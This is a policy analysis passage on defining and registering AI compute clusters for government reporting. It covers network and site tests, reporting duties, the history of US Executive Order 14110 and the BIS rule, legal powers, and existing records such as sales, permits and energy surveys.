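Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, so whether they can work as one system depends on the speed of the connections between them. The U.S. Department of Commerce proposed raising the Executive Order's network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second for machines "transitively connected" by data center networking. "Transitively" means that if hall A has a fast link to hall B, and B has one to C, all three count as connected even without a direct link between A and C.

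Suppose a company has three halls with 40 H100s each. Each hall peaks at about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, well below the threshold, but together they exceed it at 1.19 × 10^17. Whether the company must report depends on the network test. The last column of the table uses Scher and colleagues' boundary, which counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a job together.

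| Connection between the halls | 100 Gbit/s test | 300 Gbit/s test | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s from A to B and from B to C | 120 chips, report | 120 chips, report | 120 chips, report |
| 400 Gbit/s from A to B, 200 from B to C | 120 chips, report | 80 and 40, no report | 120 chips, report |
| 10 Gbit/s, all in one building | 40 each, no report | 40 each, no report | 120 chips, report |
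| 10 Gbit/s, three cities, separate jobs | 40 each, no report | 40 each, no report | 40 each, no report |

The second row shows how easily an owner could avoid the 300-gigabit test. The company keeps its fast network inside each hall and uses a slower link between two of the halls. A lower threshold makes this harder, because the link must be even slower and so holds back more of the work. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second partly because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so the test doesn't cover people's home computers.

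A rule also has to define what its network test measures. Four cables of 100 gigabits per second carry 400 in total, but no single cable passes the 300-gigabit test, and the Commerce text doesn't specify whether to add them up. Makers also quote network speeds in different ways. NVIDIA gives the Vera Rubin rack's network speed in bytes, which are eight bits each, and adds both directions together. A rule should use the total in one direction, in bits. It should also count what the installed equipment can carry, because an owner could otherwise turn down the speed in software before each reporting date.

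The definition of a cluster should explicitly include single machines. With a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, it made sense to define a cluster as a set of connected machines, because no single machine could reach that threshold. But a single rack now exceeds the lower threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s, and its owner could argue that it is one machine, connected to no others, and therefore not a cluster.

The bigger weakness of any network test is that it suits training much better than inference. Copies of a finished model can run on separate servers that never exchange data, so the three halls could serve as many users without a link between them as with a fast one. Inference is one of the better reasons for a speed threshold, so a definition based only on network links would miss much of what the register is meant to cover.

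Counting all the chips on one site as one cluster avoids this, and an inspector can check a site more easily than a network diagram. But two unrelated companies with 60 H100s each in the same rented hall would then count as one cluster of 120, and neither would know that the other had pushed it over the threshold. The site test should therefore apply only to chips with the same owner or operator.

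### Training across several sites

The three halls also show how far slow connections prevent joint training. Suppose they train a 10-billion-parameter model together, with each hall processing a million tokens per step before they combine their updates. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so at 40% utilization each hall takes just under four seconds per step.

At 16 bits per parameter, an update is 160 gigabits. Sending it over a 100 gigabit per second link takes 1.6 seconds, so the chips would spend about 70% of the time working even if they sat idle during the transfer. At 1 gigabit per second, sending it takes 160 seconds, and the chips would be idle almost 98% of the time. The network speeds in the two American texts are reasonable for this kind of training.

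If the halls exchange updates less often, a connection a hundred times slower than the Executive Order's figure would be good enough. Each hall can train its own copy of the model for 500 steps, a little over half an hour, before all three average their results. At that speed, 1 gigabit per second, the exchange still takes 160 seconds, but that is only 8% of the total time. A larger model doesn't change the ratio much, because the steps and the exchange both take longer.

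This estimate doesn't account for the copies drifting apart between exchanges, which may make the averaged model learn less from the same amount of computation. Only experiments can measure how much less. The estimate also assumes that each hall can hold the whole model in memory. For this reason, Scher and colleagues include a memory limit in their definition as well as a speed limit. Their 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a set of slower chips with more than that also counts as a covered cluster. The equivalent limit for 102 H100s would be 8,160 gigabytes. It takes 29 MI355X chips to exceed that limit, but 40 to reach the speed threshold.

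Suppliers already advertise computing across sites to large companies. NVIDIA, for example, sells networking equipment that it says lets AI work scale across several data centers. This sales claim doesn't show how efficiently a particular model trains, but a definition that limits a cluster to one building is clearly becoming a poor match for what the equipment is meant to do.

Adding up everything a corporate group owns in the country solves part of the problem. The company with three halls would report 120 H100s however it connected them or split them among subsidiaries. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to companies that supply computing power, focusing on the legal entity instead of the individual data center. It includes companies that use the capacity themselves, so an AI developer can't avoid being covered by describing its cluster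 as internal.

Using group totals would make some owners report for no good reason. A hospital group with eight H100s in each of twenty hospitals has 160 in total, but it may run twenty unrelated projects on them. Leaving out sites with fewer than 16 H100-equivalents would exempt it, but would also let an owner avoid reporting 105 H100s by spreading them over seven offices with 15 in each.

Ownership doesn't help either when several companies pool their clusters, or when one customer rents from several providers that don't know about each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that providers' records cover only their own customers and aren't combined across companies. A rule against pooling has to apply to the joint job and put the duty on whoever organises it.

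### Which chips and machines to include

A threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s is too high to cover people's home gaming computers. If a gaming card ran at a fifth of an H100's speed, a person would need about 500 of them to reach it. But a warehouse with a thousand such cards on a fast network could do serious AI work, so exempting everything sold as a consumer product would be a mistake. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and rely on total computing capacity instead. A register can do the same, with the official list of ratings including gaming cards fast enough to matter.

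Scientific supercomputers need an explicit rule because their operators usually quote speed at 64 bits, which physical simulations often require. The H100 performs only 67 teraFLOPS at 64 bits. A university with 104 of them could truthfully describe its machine as a 7-petaFLOPS computer, which sounds like 7% of the threshold. The gap is far wider for chips designed mainly for AI. NVIDIA rates a whole GB300 rack at 100 teraFLOPS at 64 bits, so reaching 10^17 FLOP/s at that precision would take a thousand racks, with 72,000 chips.

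Even the 64-bit figure is now ambiguous, because Rubin reaches 33 teraFLOPS directly and up to 200 by emulation, a method that builds precise results out of lower-precision calculations. The university should rate its machine from the same official list as everybody else. The government can excuse the university from further questions after reading its entry, but exempting scientific machines from the start would give every owner a reason to call its cluster scientific.

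An installed cluster belongs on the register even when it is switched off. Chips still in boxes are harder to classify. A network test misses them because they aren't connected to anything, while Scher and colleagues would count them because they are in one place. It seems right to include them under a separate heading, since they are easy to move and the agency would otherwise learn of them only after somebody had installed them. Distributors should be exempt for stock they hold for sale, because it changes daily and their sales records would be more useful.

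Under the Commerce proposal, companies would report any cluster they planned to acquire within the next six months. That works for a company building a site for 10^20 FLOP/s, which has to arrange land and power long in advance, but a laboratory might decide to buy thirteen servers and have them running within the six months. A signed order is a better trigger for reporting than an intention, because it has a date and an inspector can ask to see it.

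### Who should report

Besides the operator, up to three parties may be involved in one cluster. The owner has the invoice and usually knows exactly which chips it bought, but it may be a leasing company that has never seen them. The landlord, who rents out data center space and electricity, knows how much power a customer draws but not necessarily what hardware is in the cabinets. The tenant knows what work it runs on the cluster, but often not how large the whole cluster is.

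If a site's owner and users all report it, the agency's totals will count the same computing capacity more than once. Epoch AI lists owners and users separately in its data on the largest sites. At New Carlisle, which had about 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, Amazon is the owner and Anthropic the user. If both reported the site, adding their reports would give 1.38 million. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has two users, OpenAI and Microsoft itself, so separate reports from the owner and each user would triple its 370,000. The data also list New Carlisle at 300,000, 470,000 and 690,000 H100-equivalents on successive dates, and an agency that treated each update as a new cluster would count the site three times.

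If the law doesn't specify who must report a cluster, it may go unreported. The Commerce proposal applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. When a leasing company owns the chips and another company runs them, each could plausibly expect the other to report.

The proposal also defined who was covered, mainly by nationality and place of incorporation. It included the foreign branches of American companies but didn't clearly include a company incorporated abroad that ran a cluster in the United States. To map domestic clusters, the duty to report should instead depend on where the chips are, whoever owns them.

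The operator is the best choice for the main reporting duty. Heim and colleagues point out that compute providers already hold billing information and basic technical data on customers' hardware use, so most of what the agency needs is in their ordinary business records. An operator can also answer follow-up questions, which a leasing company often can't. The owner should report if there is no operator in the country, and should otherwise receive a copy of the entry so it can object to mistakes. Landlords and tenants need only answer when the agency asks.

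### A model definition

The following draft puts these choices together:

1. A cluster is one or more machines with accelerators that share a site and have the same owner or operator. Accelerators on different sites, or with different owners, belong to one cluster if a private network connects them, directly or through other machines, at more than 100 gigabits per second in total in one direction.
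2. The size of a cluster is the sum of its chips' ratings in the agency's published list. A rating is the chip's dense speed multiplied by bit length, in the format that gives the highest result. The reporting threshold is 1.6 million teraFLOPS-bits, which is 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits.
3. A corporate group adds up all its clusters in the country, except sites below 16 H100-equivalents. If the total reaches the threshold, the group reports each site.
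4. Chips count from the date of a signed order, and continue to count when they are switched off or in storage. Stock held for sale doesn't count.
5. The operator reports, or the owner if there is no operator in the country. Each site has one entry with one number, which every later report must use.
6. Anyone who organises a single training job on several clusters that together reach the threshold reports the job, even if none of the clusters is large enough alone.

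The draft has no memory test, because a second threshold would complicate every declaration. It gives these results for the cases above, with sizes in H100-equivalents:

| Case | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen servers with 104 H100s | 104 | Operator reports |
| One server with eight Rubin chips | 71 | No report |
| One GB200 rack | 182 | Operator reports |
| One Vera Rubin rack | 637 | Operator reports |
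| Three halls of 40 H100s on one site | 120 | Operator reports, whatever the network |
| The same halls in three cities, one corporate group | 120 | Group reports three sites |
| Two unrelated companies with 60 H100s each in a rented hall | 60 each | No report |
| University machine rated at 7 petaFLOPS at 64 bits | 104 | Operator reports |
| 104 H100s in a company's storeroom | 104 | Owner reports them as stored |
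| Twenty hospitals with eight H100s each | 8 each | No report |
| Seven offices with 15 H100s each, working separately | 15 each | No report |
| One customer training across three providers, 40 H100s from each | 120 | Customer reports the job |

The definition is weakest in the last two rows, where it relies almost entirely on the person pooling the computing to report it honestly. The seven offices could start working together at any time, and the owner would then have to report a job that nobody else could see. The customer with three providers would also have to report the pooling, because each provider sees only 40 H100s rented to someone and has no reason to suspect anything.

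## Legal powers to require reports

Once a government has defined a cluster, it needs a law that requires owners to report on theirs. The main precedent is a US executive order that required owners to report very large clusters from October 2023 to January 2025. The US government never finished the rule that would have made those reports routine.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two duties (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing very large models had to provide information about training, security and safety tests. Any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

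The threshold of 10^20 operations per second was provisional, and the Secretary was supposed to update it regularly. It applied only to machines that were in a single data center and met the order's network test.

Both duties were legally based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president ensure American industry can supply the national defense. A different part of the order, on foreign customers of American cloud providers, relied on national emergency powers.

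The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sent out a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. That day, the law firm Akin Gump reported in *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at a Stanford event.

BIS later explained in the Federal Register (2024) that it sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop large models. A company that owned a large cluster but only rented it out may therefore not have received the survey.

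The questions seem to have been mostly about models too. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) commented on several of them in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). These covered performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators and the idea of pausing development.

There seems to be no public account of the survey's answers. Nearly eight months after the survey, BIS still estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Either BIS hadn't learned the exact number from the survey or it chose not to reveal it.

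### The proposed quarterly rule

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting system. Companies would send a notice by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, covering any reportable activities they planned for the next six months.

Suppose a company planned to buy 120,000 H100s in August, enough to exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. Its April notice would have to include the purchase, because that notice would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification, though it could ask for more time to clarify.

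A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop writing.

This system had two flaws that would have made it a poor source for a register. First, the U.S. Department of Commerce defined the reportable activity as acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, which didn't clearly include continuing to run one. A company could report its purchase, confirm seven times that nothing had changed, and then stop reporting while the cluster kept running. Under the explanatory notes, however, companies would keep filing for as long as they met the requirements.

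The second flaw is that the draft didn't require BIS to ask about a cluster's location or computing power, which the executive order had asked for. The four topics that BIS's questions had to cover were all about models: how the company trained and protected them, who held the trained parameters, how the models performed in safety tests, and other risks. BIS could have added questions about clusters, since the four topics were a minimum.

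A rule for a register should require anyone who has a cluster to report it, and to send a final notice when the cluster closes or changes hands. The legal text should list the facts that must be reported.

### The cost estimate and the comments

BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, this is 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's work. BIS gave no separate estimate for the cluster questions.

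Three trade associations called the estimate too low, citing their members' experience: SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). None offered its own figure. Their members would have had to do the work, so they were in a position to know, but they also had an interest in a lighter rule.

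The Chamber said the hours would come from the teams that run the hardware, build the models and test them, from lawyers, and from the business staff who forecast customers' demand for computing. The forecasters would presumably be needed because of the six-month look-ahead. A rule triggered by signed orders would avoid most of that forecasting.

The workload created by a register at 10^17 FLOP/s depends more on the length of the questionnaire than on the exact number of owners. If a thousand owners each spent 333 hours a year on it, they would do the work of almost 190 full-time employees. A half-day form twice a year would take the equivalent of four or five. A government that wants a low threshold therefore has to keep questions about models out of the basic form.

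The associations' other requests were mostly reasonable:

- CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once a year.
- CCIA wanted 60 days to answer follow-up questions instead of 30.
- All three asked what a company had to do about a cluster it had already reported. CCIA proposed a simple confirmation that the cluster was still operating.
- CCIA and SIIA wanted a consistent method for measuring compute.

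None of the three asked BIS to drop the duty to report clusters. Two reports a year would also suit a register if new clusters didn't have to wait for the next reporting date. A separate notice within 30 days of a signed order would avoid that delay.

Other commenters objected to the whole approach. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Hodan Omaar (2024) argued that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. This is a problem for a rule about models, but less so for a list of hardware, which doesn't rank models. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule.

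The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked BIS to broaden the quarterly reports and add a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware (Hamza Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). The registry would have come closer to mapping clusters than anything in BIS's draft.

### The revocation

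Sources disagree about which order ended Executive Order 14110. The OECD's database of AI policies (OECD, 2026) incorrectly names Executive Order 14179 and misdates that order to 20 January 2025.

President Trump's letter to the House of Representatives, printed with *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirms that Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order, along with dozens of others, on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14179, or *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came three days later and refers to Biden's order as already revoked. The two are easily confused because the later order is also worded as revoking "certain existing AI policies and directives". It affected reporting by starting a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, with instructions to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted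 with the new policy.

By then, 448 days after Biden's order, BIS's rule was still a proposal. BIS seems never to have finalized or formally withdrawn it.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but not the power to do so. BIS had also relied on the Defense Production Act itself and on Executive Order 13603 of 2012, in which the president delegated his powers under the Act. Order 13603 isn't on the January 2025 list. A later administration could in principle order another survey of clusters, as long as the Act's powers remained in force.

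### How far a survey power reaches

The Defense Production Act lets the president require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. It specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, which it defines to include energy production and homeland security.

BIS still had to connect AI to defense. It argued that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI models and would need more powerful ones. In its view, the government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so. The government also needed to know whether the models were reliable, whether hackers could disable them and whether adversaries could use them to develop weapons.

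Critics argued that this stretched the law. One objection, in a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, was that gathering information about AI had little to do with the Act's traditional goals of boosting production, stockpiling, and giving the government priority in buying physical goods. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation called the rule an inappropriate use of emergency powers and argued that AI wasn't an emergency.

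The foundation had doubts as early as 14 November 2023, about two weeks after the order, when its investigative analyst, Thomas Kimbrell, requested Commerce's records on the legal basis for the reports. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) acknowledged the request the next day, and its letter became an exhibit to a court complaint in January 2024. Because the request was for documents, the case wouldn't have decided whether the reporting duty was lawful.

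The emergency argument looks like the weaker one. The passage BIS relied on doesn't mention an emergency, and BIS uses the same power for ordinary industry surveys. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Announces Industrial Base Survey* describes a January 2024 survey on older types of computer chips. The companies BIS contacted had to answer, and others could answer voluntarily.

The argument about purpose is harder to dismiss, but it applies mainly to the questions about models. Asking a developer for its safety test results is very different from asking what a factory can produce. Counting clusters is much more similar, because clusters are physical equipment whose capacity determines what an industry can make. A rule that covered only clusters would have been easier to defend than the one BIS wrote.

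Lowering the threshold to 10^17 FLOP/s would make the reporting requirement even harder to justify legally. BIS could plausibly describe 15 technology companies as part of the industrial base for national defense, but it would struggle to describe a hospital group with 104 H100s that way. A court might ask why the hospital's answer was necessary or appropriate.

Nearly all the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress extended them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. A register needs reports every year, so it shouldn't depend on a law that lapses if the legislature doesn't renew it in time.

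Laws differ between countries, but any government that hopes to use an existing legal power has to check that the power's stated purpose covers AI oversight, that it applies to owners outside the defense and technology industries, and that it allows repeated reports as well as a single inquiry.

### Penalties and confidentiality

BIS's draft set no penalties and would have relied on those in the general law that authorizes its surveys. It is better to set penalties specifically for a national register. The chips in a cluster at the threshold cost about $3 million, so an owner could easily afford a small fixed fine to keep the cluster secret. A daily fine that rises with the size of the cluster would work better, with criminal penalties only for deliberate concealment or false reports. A university that missed its first deadline should get a reminder before a fine.

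Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the US government can't penalize anyone for ignoring a questionnaire that doesn't display a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. BIS planned to use a number it already had for industry surveys.

The Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing companies' answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. In guidance on the chip survey, BIS also stated that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, wouldn't expose companies' answers. CCIA and the Chamber still wanted an exemption for the AI reports, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether there would be one. BIS could have removed this objection by adding a one-sentence exemption.

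They were also right to ask how BIS would handle the data. CCIA and SIIA both objected to sending sensitive information by email, and SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment doesn't help much if an attacker can read the inbox that receives both the file and its password. A law can require the agency to publish its protections before the first deadline, even if it can't specify every security measure.

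The law should specify which government bodies may see entries in the register, and for what purposes. If it only bans disclosure, the agency may not know whether it can show an entry to the police, the energy regulator or a team responding to a cyberattack.

### The law in late 2026

Neither of the January 2025 orders replaced Biden's requirement that owners report clusters. Without a final rule from BIS, owners in the United States have no federal duty under that scheme to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, let alone above 10^17.

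Laws about AI models generally can't produce a list of clusters. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the training of a model, so a company that owned 50,000 chips and rented them all out wouldn't cross it just by owning them. The usefulness of other AI laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, depends on whether their duties begin when somebody trains a model or when somebody has the hardware. Energy-reporting laws may cover the same buildings, but electricity use is only a rough guide to the number of chips inside.

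In Britain, ControlAI's bill would come closer to what a register needs by requiring providers to report their total capacity, but only if a minister had designated them.

### Voluntary surveys, statutory surveys and licensing

A government without a suitable law can start by asking politely, make answers compulsory, or require owners to get permission to operate.

| Route | Speed | Coverage | Burden |
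|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Fast, since it needs no new law | Only owners willing to answer | Low, and owners can refuse |
| Statutory survey | About three months under an existing power, much longer if it needs a new law | Every owner the agency contacts, or every owner above the threshold if the law creates a general duty | From about eight hours a year for a short form to hundreds for a questionnaire like BIS's |
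| Licensing | Slowest, since it usually needs a new law and a decision on each application | Every owner above the threshold | Highest, for both owners and the agency |

A **voluntary survey** can miss clusters even with a high response rate. If 400 of 500 companies answer, the agency can't tell whether the other 100 have no clusters or don't want to discuss them, and the owners with the most to hide are the least likely to respond. The survey is still a good way to test the form, because twenty cooperative operators can show which questions are unclear before the answers carry legal consequences.

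A **statutory survey** fixes this by requiring an answer even from companies with nothing to report. It can also be quick when the power already exists. In the United States, BIS sent its first survey in under three months. But the agency has to know whom to ask. BIS's *Industrial Base Surveys* page states that answers are compulsory for "identified entities". That was good enough at 10^20 FLOP/s, where the likely owners were a handful of famous companies, but at 10^17 there could be hundreds of owners, and the agency won't have heard of many of them.

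A new statute can avoid that limitation by requiring every owner or operator above the threshold to report, whether or not the agency has written to them. An owner who did not report would be breaking the law, and the agency could act as soon as it found the cluster. A statute would also be harder for a new government to remove than Biden's order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

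**Licensing** gives the agency the most control, because it can refuse an applicant or attach conditions. But the owner has to wait for an answer, whereas a report takes effect as soon as the owner sends it. If an agency had ten officials and each application took one of them five days, they could process about 440 applications a year, and the last of a thousand applicants would wait more than two years. A hospital that had already bought $3 million of chips could be barred from switching them on during that time.

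In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The government gave no reason, and the draft didn't cover clusters inside the United States, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of how a domestic licence would fare.

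For a register at 10^17 FLOP/s, a statutory survey with a general duty is the best of these options. Licensing is too burdensome for most of the owners involved, and a voluntary survey would miss the ones who matter most. A government that already has a power like the one BIS used should not wait for the new statute. It can send a short compulsory survey to the largest known operators within a few months, and use their answers to improve the form and estimate how many smaller owners the permanent duty would cover. The agency can find names and addresses for this first survey most quickly in records the government already holds.

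## Compiling the list from existing records

An agency can start drafting the register before the first compulsory reports arrive, because sellers, utilities, local governments and cloud companies already keep records that mention large computing equipment. The agency can use the draft to contact owners and, later, to help identify those who should have reported but didn't.

| Record | Who holds it | What it reveals | What it misses at about 100 H100s |
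|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and server sales | Chip makers, server makers, distributors | Chip type, quantity, buyer, often a delivery address | Second-hand sales, purchases abroad, later moves |
| Customs declarations | Customs authority | Importer, value, date | Equipment bought from a local distributor |
| Cloud regions | Cloud providers, on their websites | Nearest city, types of chip for rent | Number of chips, private clusters, smaller providers |
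| Grid-connection requests | Utilities and grid operators | Site, developer, power requested | Almost everything, since few clusters this small need their own connection |
| Building and air-quality permits | Local governments | Address, owner, generators, planned buildings | A server room in an existing building |
| Company filings and statements | Company registries, stock-market regulators, the companies | Major sites, partners, sometimes chip counts | Most purchases of $3 million or so |
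| Supercomputer lists | The lists' organisers | Owner, chip type, measured speed | Owners who don't enter |

### Sales and customs records

For clusters near the threshold, sales records are the most useful source, because almost every owner of 100 H100s bought them. But the chip maker may not know the final owner. Epoch AI notes that chip makers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customers, who may be server assemblers. The chips can then take weeks or months to reach a data center and begin operating. NVIDIA could have recorded a sale to an assembler in Taiwan for chips that are now in a hospital in Leeds.

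The agency should start with the distributors and server makers that sell to customers in the country, since they know what they delivered and usually where. It could ask them for every customer that bought at least 32 accelerators (four standard servers) over the past three years. Setting the cut-off well below 100 would also catch an owner that bought 104 chips from three sellers, once the agency added up the answers.

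Customs records help identify equipment that its owner imports directly. Tariff codes usually group AI servers with ordinary ones, but officials can distinguish them by filtering declarations by value per machine. At about $30,000 per chip, the H100s in one eight-chip server cost $240,000, many times the price of an ordinary server. Where a distributor is the importer, officials have to ask it for the customer's name. Goods that move within a customs union such as the EU need no declaration.

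### Grid requests, permits and public statements

Grid-connection requests reveal big sites years before they open, but many of those sites may never be built. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, approved 362 large electricity users for a joint study of new connections. Together they requested 191.8 gigawatts, roughly twice the state's record demand. Another 373 projects, requesting more than 300 gigawatts, didn't get into the study. ERCOT now checks for evidence that a project is real, such as permits and a lease or deed.

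Texas has also surveyed data centers directly, on the governor's orders. The survey covered 461 projects, all of at least 25 megawatts, which is about 190 times the power of thirteen H100 servers. It included questions about ownership, water and tax breaks. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), 95% of the projects responded, but by 3 December only six had indicated that they were open to having their individual answers published. ERCOT blamed this partly on concern about exact locations and offered to publish the county instead.

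The governor had paused grid connections for some large data centers until the audit was complete, which probably encouraged developers to answer. An agency compiling a register can also expect developers to be more willing to answer than to have their answers published, so it should promise confidentiality in its first letter.

Permits give more detail than grid requests. Most large data centers have backup diesel generators, which normally require an air-quality permit in the United States. Epoch AI uses these permits to find the number and size of a site's generators, which often indicate its peak power. The applications can also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. However, not every local government puts them online, and owners change their plans. A cluster of 104 H100s might share a generator that the building already had, or have none, in which case these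 files would not reveal it.

Companies sometimes publish the figures themselves. Crusoe, which develops data centers, reported in an annual impact report the power capacity and number of GPUs at its site in Abilene, Texas. A university or start-up may announce a much smaller cluster to attract researchers or investors, so local news is worth searching too.

Supercomputer lists such as Top500, which ranks scientific machines by measured speed, can also include clusters near the threshold. A cluster with 104 H100s has a peak speed of about 7 petaFLOPS at 64-bit precision, which may be enough to make the list. But entry is voluntary, and a company has little reason to take its cluster out of use to run the benchmark.

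### Energy reporting in the European Union

The EU already requires reports from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power (the capacity of the computing equipment, excluding cooling). Operators report to their member state, which passes the data to the European Commission, as the Green Web Foundation explains. The reports cover topics such as energy performance, renewable energy and waste heat use, none of which identifies AI chips.

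The European Commission publishes the results only as totals and averages, on an online dashboard and in a July 2025 report on the 2024 reporting period. These figures, such as the average share of renewable energy cited in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, don't help locate individual clusters. An agency in a member state should instead ask its country's energy authority for the original reports, if the law allows the authority to share them.

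Even the original records are incomplete. According to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*, the Irish energy department said the Commission acknowledged in its report that no member state could supply full information. The legal duty to report didn't produce a complete list in the first round, so an agency shouldn't treat a site's absence from the list as evidence that the site doesn't exist.

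### Energy reporting in the United States

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began with three voluntary pilot surveys. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It asked about electricity use, site characteristics, servers and cooling. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) pointed out that a company had to report on only one of its data centers.

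In November 2026, the EIA proposed Form EIA-872, an annual national survey of data centers with at least 1 megawatt of IT capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours on it, or about 8.7 hours each. A short register form might take a similar amount of time, about eight hours a year. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and the first survey would follow later that year.

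The notice doesn't say whether answers would be mandatory, although the EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, had told senators in the spring that the agency planned a mandatory survey. The EIA has reason to be careful, because it had to stop a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners, started under emergency powers, after two companies sued and called it rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters.

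The EIA would publish the answers in aggregate under a 2018 law on confidential statistics, which generally prevents agencies from using such answers for regulation or enforcement. An agency compiling the register could use the totals to judge how many large sites it was missing, but it would have to find the names of those sites elsewhere.

### Why the energy floors miss threshold clusters

The thirteen-server cluster's maximum of 133 kilowatts is about a quarter of the EU floor and an eighth of the proposed American one. It would appear in these surveys only if it shared a site with enough other equipment:

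| Case | IT power | EU scheme | Proposed US survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 H100s alone in a company building | 133 kW | No report | No report |
| 104 H100s in a university data center with 450 kW of other equipment | 583 kW | Site reports | No report |
| 104 H100s in a rented hall with 3 MW in total | 3,000 kW | Site reports | Site reports |
| 400 H100s alone | 510 kW | Site reports | No report |
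| 800 H100s alone | 1,020 kW | Site reports | Site reports |

The energy reports for the university and the rented hall cover the whole site. The H100s account for 23% of the university's power and about 4% of the hall's, but the totals don't separate them from ordinary servers. The agency would have to write to both sites and ask who has AI accelerators there. The energy records are still useful for this, because a landlord can identify a dozen tenants in reply to one letter.

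As chips become more efficient, more computing capacity can also fit below the floors. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site has 824 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to 1,019,000 H100s, or about 0.81 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The DGX H100 needs almost 1.3 kilowatts per H100. At Abilene's efficiency, an owner could have about 620 H100-equivalents before reaching the EU floor, or about 1,240 before reaching the American one.

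Lowering the floor to 100 kilowatts would cover the thirteen servers, but also a great many sites with no AI chips. A less burdensome change would be to keep the floor for energy questions and require anyone with AI accelerators above the register's threshold to answer one extra question, whatever their power use. The energy form would then serve the same purpose as the register's form, so the government might as well send the register's form.

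### What outside researchers have mapped

Epoch AI's first attempt at a list, the GPU Clusters database, relied mainly on information that owners had made public. According to the *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the team searched Google for terms like "GPU cluster", used the AI model GPT-4o to extract names from the articles, and added entries from supercomputer lists and GPU rental marketplaces. Researchers then looked up each cluster's chips, owner and location by hand. An agency could repeat these steps in its own country in a few weeks.

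The results depended heavily on how much each company had disclosed. Epoch AI estimated that it had found 43% of Meta's computing power, 10% of AWS's and none of Apple's. The database also excluded systems built after 2024 that were smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents, so a search for clusters at the threshold would have to include systems a tenth that size.

Publishing such a list can make the next one harder to compile. Epoch AI hid the names of Chinese systems and rounded their figures, partly because of reports that Chinese sources had become less open after American think tanks wrote about them. A government that finds some clusters through voluntary announcements should consider this risk before publishing names.

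Epoch AI's newer dataset covers fewer sites in more detail. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the project started with 13 of the largest American sites and used permits and satellite images to check their capacity and construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page listed 86 sites in September 2026, covering 44% of global AI compute, and the dataset had 99 sites by the end of November.

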